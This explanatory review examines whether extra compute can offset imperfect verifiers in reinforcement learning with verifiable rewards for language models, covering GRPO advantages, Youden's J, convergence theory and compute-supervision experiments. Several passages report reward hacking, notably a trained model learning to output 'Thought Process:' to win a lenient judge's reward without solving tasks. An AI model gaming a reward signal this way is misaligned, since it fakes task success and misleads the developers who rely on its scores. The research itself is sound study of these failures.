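# Whether more training compute can offset imperfect reward supervision in reinforcement learning for language models

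## How the training works, and where reward errors and compute enter

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, chiefly mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic checker scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to Tülu 3, a training recipe, and credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, with making the approach popular. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported that such training, with no human-written solutions to imitate, raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

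The checker makes mistakes. A developer can improve it or use more training compute instead, but researchers disagree about how much the extra compute helps. Some hold that errors only slow learning, while others find that a performance gap remains however long the model trains. Still others report that moderate error does little harm in the first place, and there is also evidence that more training makes the model worse when the checker makes certain kinds of errors. Much of the disagreement stems from how an error affects a single training step.

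### One training step

Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as the most common algorithm in published work on large-scale training of reasoning models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the current model samples several complete answers, called rollouts, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group.

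A verifier, meaning anything that assigns the training reward, then gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 or 0. It can be an answer key with a matching rule, a set of unit tests for a program, or a second language model acting as judge. In DeepSeek-AI's run, the model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the key. The run used test cases to check whether programs were right. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural networks to score reasoning tasks because it had observed models learning to collect reward from them without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking.

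GRPO does not use the raw reward. It compares each rollout with the rest of its group and computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in a rollout with a negative advantage. The effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and many recipes add a KL penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model. PPO, the older algorithm, trains a second network of comparable size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it does not need the second network.

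If a group of eight rollouts has four right answers and four wrong ones, a perfect verifier gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. If the verifier instead rejects one of the right answers and accepts one of the wrong ones, the group still has four rewards of each kind, so the mean and standard deviation don't change. Only the advantages of the two misjudged rollouts change sign.

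| Rollouts | Answer | Clean reward | Clean advantage | Reward with errors | Advantage with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | right | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | wrong | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| 6, 7, 8 | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Rollouts 4 and 5 now push the model in the wrong direction. The mean advantage of the right answers falls from 1 to (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, and the mean advantage of the wrong answers rises from −1 to −0.5. The update still favours right answers on average, but half as strongly.

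If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens even with a perfect verifier when prompts are far too easy or far too hard, but reward errors change how often it happens. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models to regrade the rollouts of a training run that had used a rule-based checker. Early in training, the checker found no right answer in 50% of the groups, while the regrading found none in 35%. The difference comes from prompts that the model could sometimes solve but learned nothing from.

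### False positives, false negatives and J

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts and rewards, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects and leaves unrewarded. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects.

Published figures do not always use these denominators. Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of about 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. This is a share of the rejections, although the paper's abstract loosely presents it as a share of all responses. The false-negative rate could be much lower or higher, depending on how many correct answers the checker accepted. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the false-negative rate. Across four mathematical datasets, rule-based checkers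 missed 14% of correct answers on average, though more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Such checkers have trouble with units, for instance, and may reject "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours".

A single number, J, combines the two rates. It is also known as Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier with a J of 0 accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts provide no information about correctness. One with a negative J accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. In the group of eight, the verifier accepted one of the four wrong answers and rejected one of the four right ones, so J is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. The mean advantage of the right answers fell to this same value.

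J appears here because it is the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate on average, and a right answer earns the false-positive rate plus J. Subtracting the group mean removes the shared false-positive rate but leaves this gap, which would be 1 with a perfect verifier.

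Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this slightly. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers as J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For the group of eight, this gives 1 / 0.5 = 2 without errors and 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 with them, as in the table. J exactly matches the mean advantage of the right answers here because half the group is right and the errors are balanced. If the verifier instead rejects two of the four right answers and accepts no wrong ones, J is still 0.5, but only two rewards of 1 remain, so the standard deviation drops to 0.43 and the gap is 1.15. The two right answers that kept their reward have an advantage of +1.73, while the two that lost it have −0.58, the same as all the wrong answers.

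Verifiers in use vary widely in J. The error rates that Gupta and Joshi collect for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, give a J of about 0.90 for a rule-based checker (no false positives, 10.4% false negatives) and about 0.50 for a language-model verifier (33.6% false positives, 16.2% false negatives). They also list a reward model that, on other test data, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.59. The last two verifiers have similar J but err in opposite directions. Rad and colleagues argue that the sign of J decides whether training succeeds, but *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that collapsed although the verifier's initial error rate was low.

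### Random errors, fixed label errors and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi identify four points where errors enter the training loop: the reference answer may be wrong or incomplete, software may extract the wrong part of a response, the checker itself may misjudge, and the model may be able to alter the checker or its surroundings. Whether more compute can offset an error depends less on where it enters than on whether it recurs when the model tries the same prompt again and whether the model can learn to cause it.

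A random error is drawn separately for each rollout and depends on nothing in the rollout except whether it is correct. Cai and colleagues model verifier mistakes this way, as a noisy channel that flips some fraction of the rewards. Their opening example, a checker that rejects 12/36 because the key has 1/3, fits this model only loosely. A checker that cannot reduce fractions will reject 12/36 every time, so the error depends on how the answer is written, which makes it systematic under Egashira and colleagues' definition. A model that is rewarded for 1/3 and never for 12/36 can learn to simplify. As long as the form of the answer varies haphazardly between rollouts, such rejections look much like random flips, and Egashira and colleagues found that format-based rejections delayed training in a similar way. Strictly random errors occur mainly in experiments where researchers flip rewards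 on purpose.

A fixed label error is a wrong reference answer attached to a prompt. Every rollout for that prompt is graded against the same wrong answer, including on later passes over the data. Xu and colleagues found three such questions in their dataset while checking something else. Wrong labels can be far more common. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators graded steps of mathematical reasoning, but its source is a comment on the dataset's public issue tracker.

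A wrong answer key affects a group differently from scattered flips. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, four are right. If the answer key is wrong and no rollout matches it, all eight score 0 and the group has no effect. If one of the wrong rollouts matches the key, only that rollout earns a reward. Its advantage is +2.65, because a single reward among eight is far from the mean relative to the small standard deviation, and the other seven rollouts, including all four right ones, get −0.38. J within this group is 1 − 0.25 − 1 = −0.25. A dataset can therefore have an overall J well above zero and still contain prompts on which every step trains the model toward a wrong answer.

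An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the model can learn to trigger. The clearest cases come from judging models. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which the judge tended to accept any response that opened like a piece of reasoning, and by the end 94.26% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". If a few rollouts in a group contain the phrase and earn a reward whether or not they are right, the advantage formula associates the phrase with positive advantages, and the update makes it more common in later groups. Once nearly every rollout triggers the error, nearly every reward is 1, so the training reward looks excellent and the advantages shrink to zero.

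Training can reinforce the phrase only if the model occasionally produces it, so a weakness that an outside attacker could find may never appear in a given run. When it does appear, the verifier's error rates change. Egashira and colleagues point out that random errors keep the same false-positive and false-negative rates throughout training, whereas the rates of systematic errors change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. A J measured on a fixed sample of answers before the run may therefore not describe the verifier halfway through it.

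### What training compute consists of

The compute used in a run depends on the number of steps, the prompts in each step, the rollouts for each prompt and the tokens in each rollout. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the version of its model trained only with reinforcement learning, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That makes 512 rollouts per step and about 5.3 million in all, over 1.6 passes through the questions. The length limit was 32,768 tokens per rollout until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that.

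Training compute can be estimated from the number of tokens processed. Wolfe gives a rule of thumb that running a model on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and the backward pass that computes the update takes about four more. A rollout token therefore takes about two operations per parameter to generate and another six to train on. Wolfe quotes an estimate of 100,000 GPU hours for the R1-Zero run, or 3.75% of the compute used for the model's initial training on text. He also quotes a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

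Sampling more rollouts per prompt and training for more steps have different effects, even when they use the same amount of compute. If response lengths hold steady, going from 16 to 32 rollouts per prompt takes about as much compute as going from 10,400 to 20,800 steps. The extra rollouts come from the same model on the same prompt. They make the group mean less noisy and give the model more chances to answer a hard prompt correctly at least once, but they don't add updates. They also don't correct a wrong answer key, because every rollout is scored against the same key. Extra steps add updates, on new or repeated prompts, and the verifier has to score the output of a model that has changed during training.

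Changes to the other two quantities, prompts per step and the token limit, can make a comparison harder to interpret. More prompts per step spread each update over more questions. A higher token limit lets the model reason for longer, and R1-Zero's accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit. If a noisy run catches up with a clean one after a change like that, the result is not evidence that additional sampling or training cancelled the verifier's errors.

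### Three meanings of "offset"

Saying that compute offsets reward errors means comparing a run that has those errors with a clean run, whose verifier makes no mistakes. The comparison must use true accuracy, measured by an error-free check not used in training, because the training reward itself contains the errors. Even with this comparison, "compute offsets reward errors" can mean three different things.

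- **Same ceiling.** The ceiling of a training recipe is the true accuracy it approaches as compute grows without limit. Errors are offset in this sense if the noisy run and the clean run have the same ceiling, however long the noisy run takes to approach it.
- **Catching up with a smaller clean run.** The noisy run reaches the accuracy of a clean run that used less compute. The ratio between the two budgets is the compute multiplier: a noisy run that needs 2,000 steps to reach what a clean run reached in 1,000, with all else equal, has a multiplier of 2 at that accuracy.
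- **Parity at equal compute.** The noisy run matches a clean run of the same size. For this to hold, the errors must cost nothing, or so little that the difference does not matter.

The answers can differ for the same pair of runs. Suppose the clean run in that example reaches 70% at step 1,000 and 74% at step 2,000, while the noisy run doesn't reach 70% until step 2,000. The noisy run has then matched a clean run half as long, but it is four points behind at equal compute. Whether it can ever reach 74% depends on its ceiling, which two points on a curve are not enough to determine. Even if both runs have the same ceiling, the multiplier need not stay at 2 and can keep growing as the target accuracy approaches that ceiling.

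The opposing sides often make different comparisons. Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate", which is a claim about the ceiling. Huang and colleagues found that, in runs of finite length, the advantage of a better verifier did not shrink as training went on. Studies that report tolerance of noisy rewards mostly compare runs of equal length and judge the remaining loss small. Gupta and Joshi combine two of these comparisons when they say that random errors mostly slow learning but also lower final accuracy under a fixed budget. If errors are exploitable and additional steps reduce true accuracy, there may be no compute multiplier large enough to match the clean run's result.

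## The view that reward errors slow learning but do not change where it ends

Rad and colleagues give the fullest argument that compute can make up for a faulty verifier. They claim that training with noisy rewards has the same ceiling as training with clean rewards as long as J is above zero, so a developer with enough compute can reach that ceiling despite the errors. They first posted the argument in January 2026 and published a revised version at ICML later that year. In both versions, they derive an equation for how the share of wrong answers changes during training, then test it on a small coding model with deliberately corrupted rewards.

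The intuition is that random errors average out. When J is positive, right answers receive more reward on average than wrong ones throughout training, so the average update always points in the same direction.

### Deriving the equation

The derivation follows a single prompt. Let p be the probability that the model answers it wrongly, so that its accuracy on the prompt is 1 − p. All the wrong answers count as one option and all the right answers as another. A single number z, the log-odds of a wrong answer, then describes the model:

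z = log(p / (1 − p))

An update pushes up the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its advantage. Raising z slightly increases the log-probability of a wrong answer at a rate of 1 − p and decreases that of a right answer at a rate of p. The model samples wrong answers with probability p and right ones with probability 1 − p, so the average change in z per step is

−η p(1 − p) × (mean advantage of right answers − mean advantage of wrong answers)

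where η is the learning rate. The gap in brackets is J/σ(p), as the previous section explained, with σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards. It depends on p because the verifier accepts a share q of all rollouts, and that share changes as the model improves:

q = (1 − false-negative rate) − Jp, and σ(p) = √(q(1 − q))

The last step converts the change in z into a change in p. A small change in the log-odds moves p by p(1 − p) times as much. This gives the equation on which the whole argument rests, with t counting training steps:

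dp/dt = −η (J/σ(p)) p²(1 − p)²

With a perfect verifier, σ(p) is √(p(1 − p)) and the equation reduces to dp/dt = −η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2). The share of wrong answers falls by 0.125η per step at p = 0.5, but by only 0.027η at p = 0.1. A model therefore learns fastest on prompts it solves about half the time, and more slowly on those it nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, every factor other than J is positive. The sign of J therefore settles the direction:

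- **J above zero.** p falls towards 0 from any starting point below 1, and accuracy on the prompt approaches 100%.
- **J equal to zero.** The average push vanishes, and p moves only by the luck of sampling.
- **J below zero.** p rises towards 1, and training removes right answers.

Equations of this kind come from evolutionary biology, where a type with above-average fitness spreads through a population. Here the advantage corresponds to fitness. The learning rate and σ(p) change how fast one kind of answer replaces the other, but they cannot change which kind is replaced.

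Real prompts have several right solutions and many wrong ones, and Rad and colleagues extend the equation to cover them by adding a factor that depends on how concentrated each set of solutions is. The factor is small when the model spreads its answers over many solutions, which slows learning, but it is always positive and so cannot reverse the direction of learning. Among the right solutions, the one that starts out most likely eventually displaces the rest. The wrong solutions become more evenly spread as their total probability shrinks. Reward errors slow these changes too, but as long as J is positive, they do not affect which right solution ends up dominant.

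### How much extra training the theory requires

In the January version, Rad and colleagues infer that training with a verifier whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. Their supporting formula, equation 9, makes the ratio of noisy to clean training speed proportional to 1/J. Read literally, this means errors speed up training, so the ratio appears to be upside down. Speed should rise with J, and the number of steps should rise with 1/J.

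The ICML version drops this formula, and Rad and colleagues instead measure progress in rescaled time, which advances by η|J|/σ(p) per training step. Every run with a positive J follows the same curve in rescaled time. But the rate depends on p as well as J, so errors do not slow learning by the same factor throughout a run. Their project page has a simpler equation that keeps σ(p) at its error-free value and multiplies the learning speed by J. Under that equation, the compute multiplier would be 1/J at every accuracy.

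With the full equation, the multiplier at J = 0.5 is exactly 2 when p is 0.5 and the two error rates are equal. It is also 2 at every p for a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, the slowdown late in training depends on which type of error the verifier makes.

When a model under a perfect verifier is nearly always right, almost every reward is 1 and σ(p) is close to zero. Dividing by it gives the rare wrong answer a very large negative advantage, which keeps learning moving. False negatives take this boost away. Even a model that is always right then receives some rewards of 0, so the standard deviation settles at σ₀ = √(f(1 − f)), where f is the false-negative rate, instead of shrinking to nothing. Rad and colleagues derive what this does to the share of wrong answers late in training:

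- clean rewards: p ≈ 4 / (η²t²)
- false positives only: p ≈ 4 / (η²Jt²)
- any false negatives: p ≈ σ₀ / (ηJt)

Doubling the number of steps cuts the remaining wrong answers to a quarter in a clean run but only to a half in a run with false negatives. Solving each formula for t and dividing by the clean result gives the compute multiplier. Rad and colleagues do not report the multipliers below, which are calculated from the published formulas.

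In this theory, false negatives slow late training more than false positives do. With false negatives, the late multiplier is σ₀/(2J√p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. If both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6 and σ₀ is 0.4. The noisy run then needs about 3.3 times as many steps as the clean run to reach p = 0.01, and about 10.5 times as many to reach p = 0.001. With false positives only, the late multiplier stays at 1/√J, which is 1.3 for the same J.

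These formulas describe only the end of a run. Solving the full equation from a start at p = 0.5 adds the earlier steps, and gives these multipliers for three verifiers that all have a J of 0.6:

| Accuracy to reach on the prompt | 40% false positives only | 20% of each | 40% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1.3 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 1.3 | 10.8 | 13.1 |

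The multiplier can grow while the gap in accuracy shrinks. With each type of error at 20%, the noisy run is at 80% accuracy when the clean run reaches 90%, at 95% when the clean run reaches 99%, and at 98.8% when it reaches 99.9%. "Rate, not fate" can therefore be true even if the last few points of accuracy require too much compute to be practical.

The largest of these slowdowns also depend on very large groups. The late formulas assume many more than 1/p rollouts per prompt, so that the standard deviation measured in the group matches σ(p). In a group of eight, a lone wrong answer gets an advantage of only −2.65, and the clean run loses its late acceleration. With groups of eight, the same calculation gives a multiplier that levels off at about 1.7 with false positives only, 2.1 with 20% of each error and 2.3 with false negatives only. False negatives still slow learning the most, but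 by a much smaller margin.

On hard prompts the ranking reverses, and false positives slow learning more than false negatives. When the model is almost always wrong, a perfect verifier gives nearly every rollout a 0, so a rare right answer stands out. False positives give some wrong answers a 1, which keeps the standard deviation up and makes the right answer stand out less. By symmetry, a verifier with 20% false positives and 20% false negatives multiplies the steps needed to raise accuracy on a prompt from 1% to 50% by 3.8, the same factor as in the table. False positives therefore slow learning more while p is above one half, and false negatives slow it more once p is below that. When a developer trains on problems the model can barely solve, a lenient verifier does more harm than the late formulas suggest.

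### The coding experiment

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, each with unit tests that served as the error-free check. During training, they flipped the tests' verdicts at random, at rates chosen to give values of J between −0.1 and 1. Each run used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and lasted two passes over the data, or 1,410 steps. They ran each setting with five random seeds and scored validation answers using the tests' original verdicts.

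| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Validation accuracy | Change from base model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row, and a model still improved when the verifier rejected 70% of its correct programs. This is good evidence for the boundary at J = 0 but much weaker evidence for a shared ceiling, because every noisy run finished below the clean one. The accuracy curves for positive J were still rising after 1,410 steps, which fits slower learning but could also happen with a lower ceiling. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the exact behaviour in the limit. Each run used fewer than 200,000 rollouts, against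 about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. They did not extend the noisy runs to see whether they caught up, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested that question directly.

The sizes of the gains only partly match the equation. At p = 0.5, the equation predicts learning at 70% of the clean speed with the J = 0.7 verifier and at 42% with either J = 0.3 verifier. The J = 0.7 run achieved 73% of the clean run's gain. The J = 0.3 run with false negatives achieved 40%, and the J = 0.3 run with false positives achieved only 23%.

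The reward's standard deviation explains the difference between the two J = 0.3 runs better than the late-training formulas that Rad and colleagues use in the January version. In those formulas, wrong answers disappear faster when there are no false negatives, but the run without false negatives did worse. The ICML version uses the standard deviation instead. The base model solved only 12.8% of the validation problems, so p was far above one half for most of them, where false positives slow learning more than false negatives do. According to the equation, at p = 0.872 the model learns about 2.3 times as fast with the false-negative verifier as with the false-positive one.

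The same value of p also implies that learning should be no faster with the J = 0.7 verifier than with the J = 0.3 verifier with false negatives, yet the J = 0.7 run gained almost twice as much. A mix of easy and hard problems might account for both results, because an average accuracy of 12.8% can combine problems that the model often solves with many that it never does. Group size also matters, because if the verifier rejects 70% of right answers and few answers are right, most groups of eight contain no reward.

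The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation predicts. At the base model's average accuracy, such a verifier should push accuracy down at about 7% of the speed at which clean rewards push it up, and more slowly still as right answers become rare. Accuracy instead fell almost to zero. As a partial explanation, Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer responses that run past the token limit, which the training software gives a reward of 0. Some otherwise correct attempts are then marked wrong because they were cut off, which adds false negatives that the experimenters did not choose and lowers J further.

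The ICML version adds a test with a different algorithm, model and task. Rad and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. After two epochs, accuracy rose from about 24% to 63–64% in runs with positive J, stayed at 21–22% with J near zero, and fell to 1–3% with negative J. The positive runs ended close together, which fits a shared ceiling better than the coding results do. The test also shows that the boundary at J = 0 is not specific to GRPO, since it appears under PPO, which assigns credit to individual tokens.

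Cai and colleagues offer a different kind of support. If random errors only shrink the useful part of the reward, undoing the shrinkage should restore most of what they cost. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on maths problems while flipping 10% of the rewards for wrong answers and 20% of those for right ones, which gives a J of 0.7. One of their corrections replaces each reward r with

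(r − false-positive rate) / J

With the correction, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. On average, a right answer earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same as under a perfect verifier. On six benchmarks, scored by whether at least one of eight attempts was right, models trained with the correction did better than those trained on uncorrected rewards and close to as well as those trained on clean ones. This fits the idea that random errors weaken the signal without redirecting it. It does not show that extra training steps would have the same effect as the correction, because Cai and colleagues did not vary the length of the run.

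### Where the assumptions give way

The equation describes an idealised training run. Each simplification matters to whether a developer can rely on the promised endpoint.

Training with reward errors reaches the same endpoint only if J stays positive for the whole run. Rad and colleagues note that J may drift during training, in which case the equation gives only the direction of learning at that moment, but their experiments kept the flip rates fixed. Gupta and Joshi report that, for a verifier that judges answers without a reference solution, the share of wrong answers correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers became stronger. If that verifier also rejected 20% of right answers throughout, its J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03, and the same training that had helped would begin to do harm. These measurements compared different models rather than following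 one through reinforcement learning, so they show that such a drift is possible but not how common it is.

The equation applies to each prompt separately, so each has its own p and J. The same verifier can have very different error rates on different prompts. In measurements that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Such a verifier slows learning most on the prompts where the model has the most left to learn. Under the equation, if a wrong answer key makes J negative on a prompt, training moves the model towards the wrong answer, regardless of the number of steps.

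A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one affects its answers to others. The theory omits this effect, which could help or hurt learning. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, reversed the rewards for whole questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed for 30% of the questions, although the average J was still 0.4. A Qwen model kept learning with an even larger share reversed. Neither the average J nor a separate equation for each prompt explains why the two models responded so differently.

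If p is exactly 1, the equation keeps it there, because training cannot reinforce a right answer that the model never gives. The claim that noisy and clean rewards lead to the same endpoint therefore applies to prompts that the model already solves occasionally. On other prompts, training with clean rewards is stuck too. Extra rollouts may produce a first right answer, but this compensates for the prompt's difficulty rather than the verifier's mistakes.

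The equation describes the average effect of updates so small that GRPO's clipping rule rarely applies. Rad and colleagues show that clipping does not change the direction of learning in that case. Real updates may not be that small. The equation predicts no systematic gain from random rewards, which have a J of 0, but Gupta and Joshi report experiments in which such rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

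One proposed explanation is that clipping amplifies the model's existing habits, and that writing out code-like reasoning is a useful habit for this model. Other explanations are that the model had seen test problems before, or that it was already strong. The gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The result is therefore a poor reason to trust random rewards, but it shows that accuracy on a familiar benchmark can rise without any information from the verifier. If a noisy run appears to catch up on such a benchmark, part of its progress may come from something other than errors averaging out.

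The view that reward errors do not change where learning ends assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With false negatives, the number of wrong answers falls only in inverse proportion to training time, so a run of any finite length stops short of the endpoint. Many developers also stop after a set number of passes through the data. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, found that random reward flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, in runs with a fixed number of passes and a KL penalty. Those runs did not use clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the reward errors do not account for the whole loss.

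The KL penalty changes the theory's own conclusion. Its pull towards the reference copy grows as the model moves away, while the push from the rewards weakens as wrong answers become rare. Training stops making progress where the two balance. Rad and colleagues show that for any positive penalty there is exactly one such point, strictly between p = 0 and p = 1. Leaving out the factor for multiple solutions, the balance is

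(J/σ(p)) p(1 − p) = β × (log-odds of a wrong answer in the reference model − log-odds now)

where β is the strength of the penalty. For a prompt that the reference model solves half the time, with β set to 0.05, a clean verifier brings accuracy to about 97%. A verifier with 20% of each error brings it to about 91%. Both runs stay at those levels however long they continue. The six-point difference is then a difference in ceiling, which a developer can reduce by weakening the penalty or improving the verifier, but not by adding steps.

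## The view that the gap persists however much compute is added

In a workshop paper, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with deliberately corrupted rewards and increased the number of rollouts per prompt. This tested whether enough extra compute would let noisy runs catch up with clean ones, as it should if reward errors only slow learning. They report that the accuracy gap between clean and noisy runs persisted and that returns to extra rollouts diminished sharply. They conclude that verifier quality and training compute are not interchangeable, and that reducing false negatives helps more than adding compute alone.

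The paper's results support the claim that severe verifier errors take a lot of compute to offset. They give weaker support to the claim that compute cannot replace verifier quality, because the paper's formulas and appendix show that many extra rollouts can make up for errors. The runs were also too short to show what performance training with a noisy verifier eventually reaches.

### The experiment

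Mitsuhashi and colleagues used GRPO to train the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes the dataset as about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. During training, Mitsuhashi and colleagues flipped the checker's verdicts at random, separately for each rollout. The false-positive and false-negative rates each ranged from 0 to 0.5.

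They trained each model on 36 combinations of the two rates, using 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per prompt for each combination, for a total of 108 runs per model. J ranges from 1, when there are no errors, to 0, when both rates are 0.5, so the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts some learning in every run except those where J = 0.

Every run made one pass through the training problems, about 234 steps at 32 prompts per step. Each run generated 60,000 rollouts in the smallest setting and 240,000 in the largest. All runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

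Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained each combination with only one random seed. On 1,000 test problems, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2 points, before accounting for random variation in training. A formula fitted to all 108 runs averages out some of this noise, but a comparison between two runs can easily mislead. Evidence this limited is common in the field. Gupta and Joshi found that, of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and that several central results rest on a single seed.

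### What a doubling of rollouts is worth

Mitsuhashi and colleagues summarise the runs with a formula for final validation accuracy. For the 1.5B model, with r rollouts per prompt and FP and FN standing for the two error rates, it is

accuracy = 0.508 + 0.0344 log₂ r + 0.565 FP + 0.577 FN − 0.936 FP² − 1.052 FN² − 1.978 FP × FN

With clean rewards, the formula gives accuracies of 61.1% for 8 rollouts, 64.6% for 16 and 68.0% for 32. Each doubling adds about 3.4 points, but the second takes twice as many additional rollouts as the first. Returns therefore diminish even with clean rewards, so reward errors are not the cause.

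The formula also implies how many times the number of rollouts must double to recover the accuracy lost to verifier errors. This is the loss in percentage points divided by 3.4. The figures below apply the formula to a 1.5B model whose verifier makes both types of error equally often. Mitsuhashi and colleagues do not report these figures themselves.

| Error rate of each type | J | Change in accuracy at equal rollouts (points) | Rollouts needed to match a clean run |
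|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | +7 | no extra |
| 20% | 0.6 | +7 | no extra |
| 30% | 0.4 | −1 | 1.3 times as many |
| 40% | 0.2 | −18 | 36 times as many |
| 50% | 0 | −42 | 4,800 times as many |

When the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates are both 40%, a noisy run would need about 290 rollouts per prompt to match a clean run with 8. This is a long extrapolation, because the main experiment stopped at 32 rollouts, and going from 8 to 32 gains only 6.9 points. Improving the verifier is far more effective at this error rate, since reducing the false-negative rate from 40% to about 37% adds as much accuracy as doubling the rollouts.

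The 0.5B model gains more from extra rollouts but also loses more to errors. According to the formula for that model, doubling the rollouts adds about 6 points, while 20% of each error subtracts about 7 points and 40% subtracts about 30. To match a clean run, a noisy run therefore needs about 2.2 times as many rollouts at 20% and 28 times as many at 40%. The main experiment includes enough rollouts to offset the smaller loss. Going from 8 to 32 adds about 12 points, so a run with 32 rollouts and 20% of each error should finish about 5 points ahead of a clean run with 8.

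These results are evidence against parity at equal compute when errors are severe. Losses of 18 points in one model and 30 in the other are too large to attribute to the choice of seed or the size of the test set. The smaller model also appears to lose accuracy at the 20% error rate.

It is harder to establish whether the gap persists as rollouts increase. The formula has separate terms for rollouts and errors, so the gap between a clean run and a noisy run with the same number of rollouts is identical at 8, 32 or 3,200. The constant gap is therefore built into the formula, and only the individual accuracies at each rollout count could support it. Each estimate of how the gap changes between 8 and 32 rollouts draws on four runs, which gives it a standard error of about 3 points. A slowly closing gap would be easy to miss over that fourfold range.

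### Why the formula predicts that errors help

The first two rows of the table are odd because, taken literally, they mean that a developer with a perfect verifier should corrupt its verdicts to gain 7 points. The prediction for false negatives alone is just as strange. Predicted accuracy rises until the verifier rejects 27% of correct answers, when accuracy is about 8 points above the clean run. At 50%, it is still more than 2 points above.

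This conflicts with the paper's claim that false negatives steadily degrade performance. In the formula, accuracy falls with every increase in false negatives only when the false-positive rate exceeds about 29%.

Mild noise might actually help. Plesner and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, suggest that it can act as a regulariser. A simpler explanation is that a quadratic curve is the wrong shape for the data. It cannot stay flat and then drop sharply, so if the accuracies do that, the best-fitting quadratic will bulge upwards in the middle and sit too low at the noise-free end.

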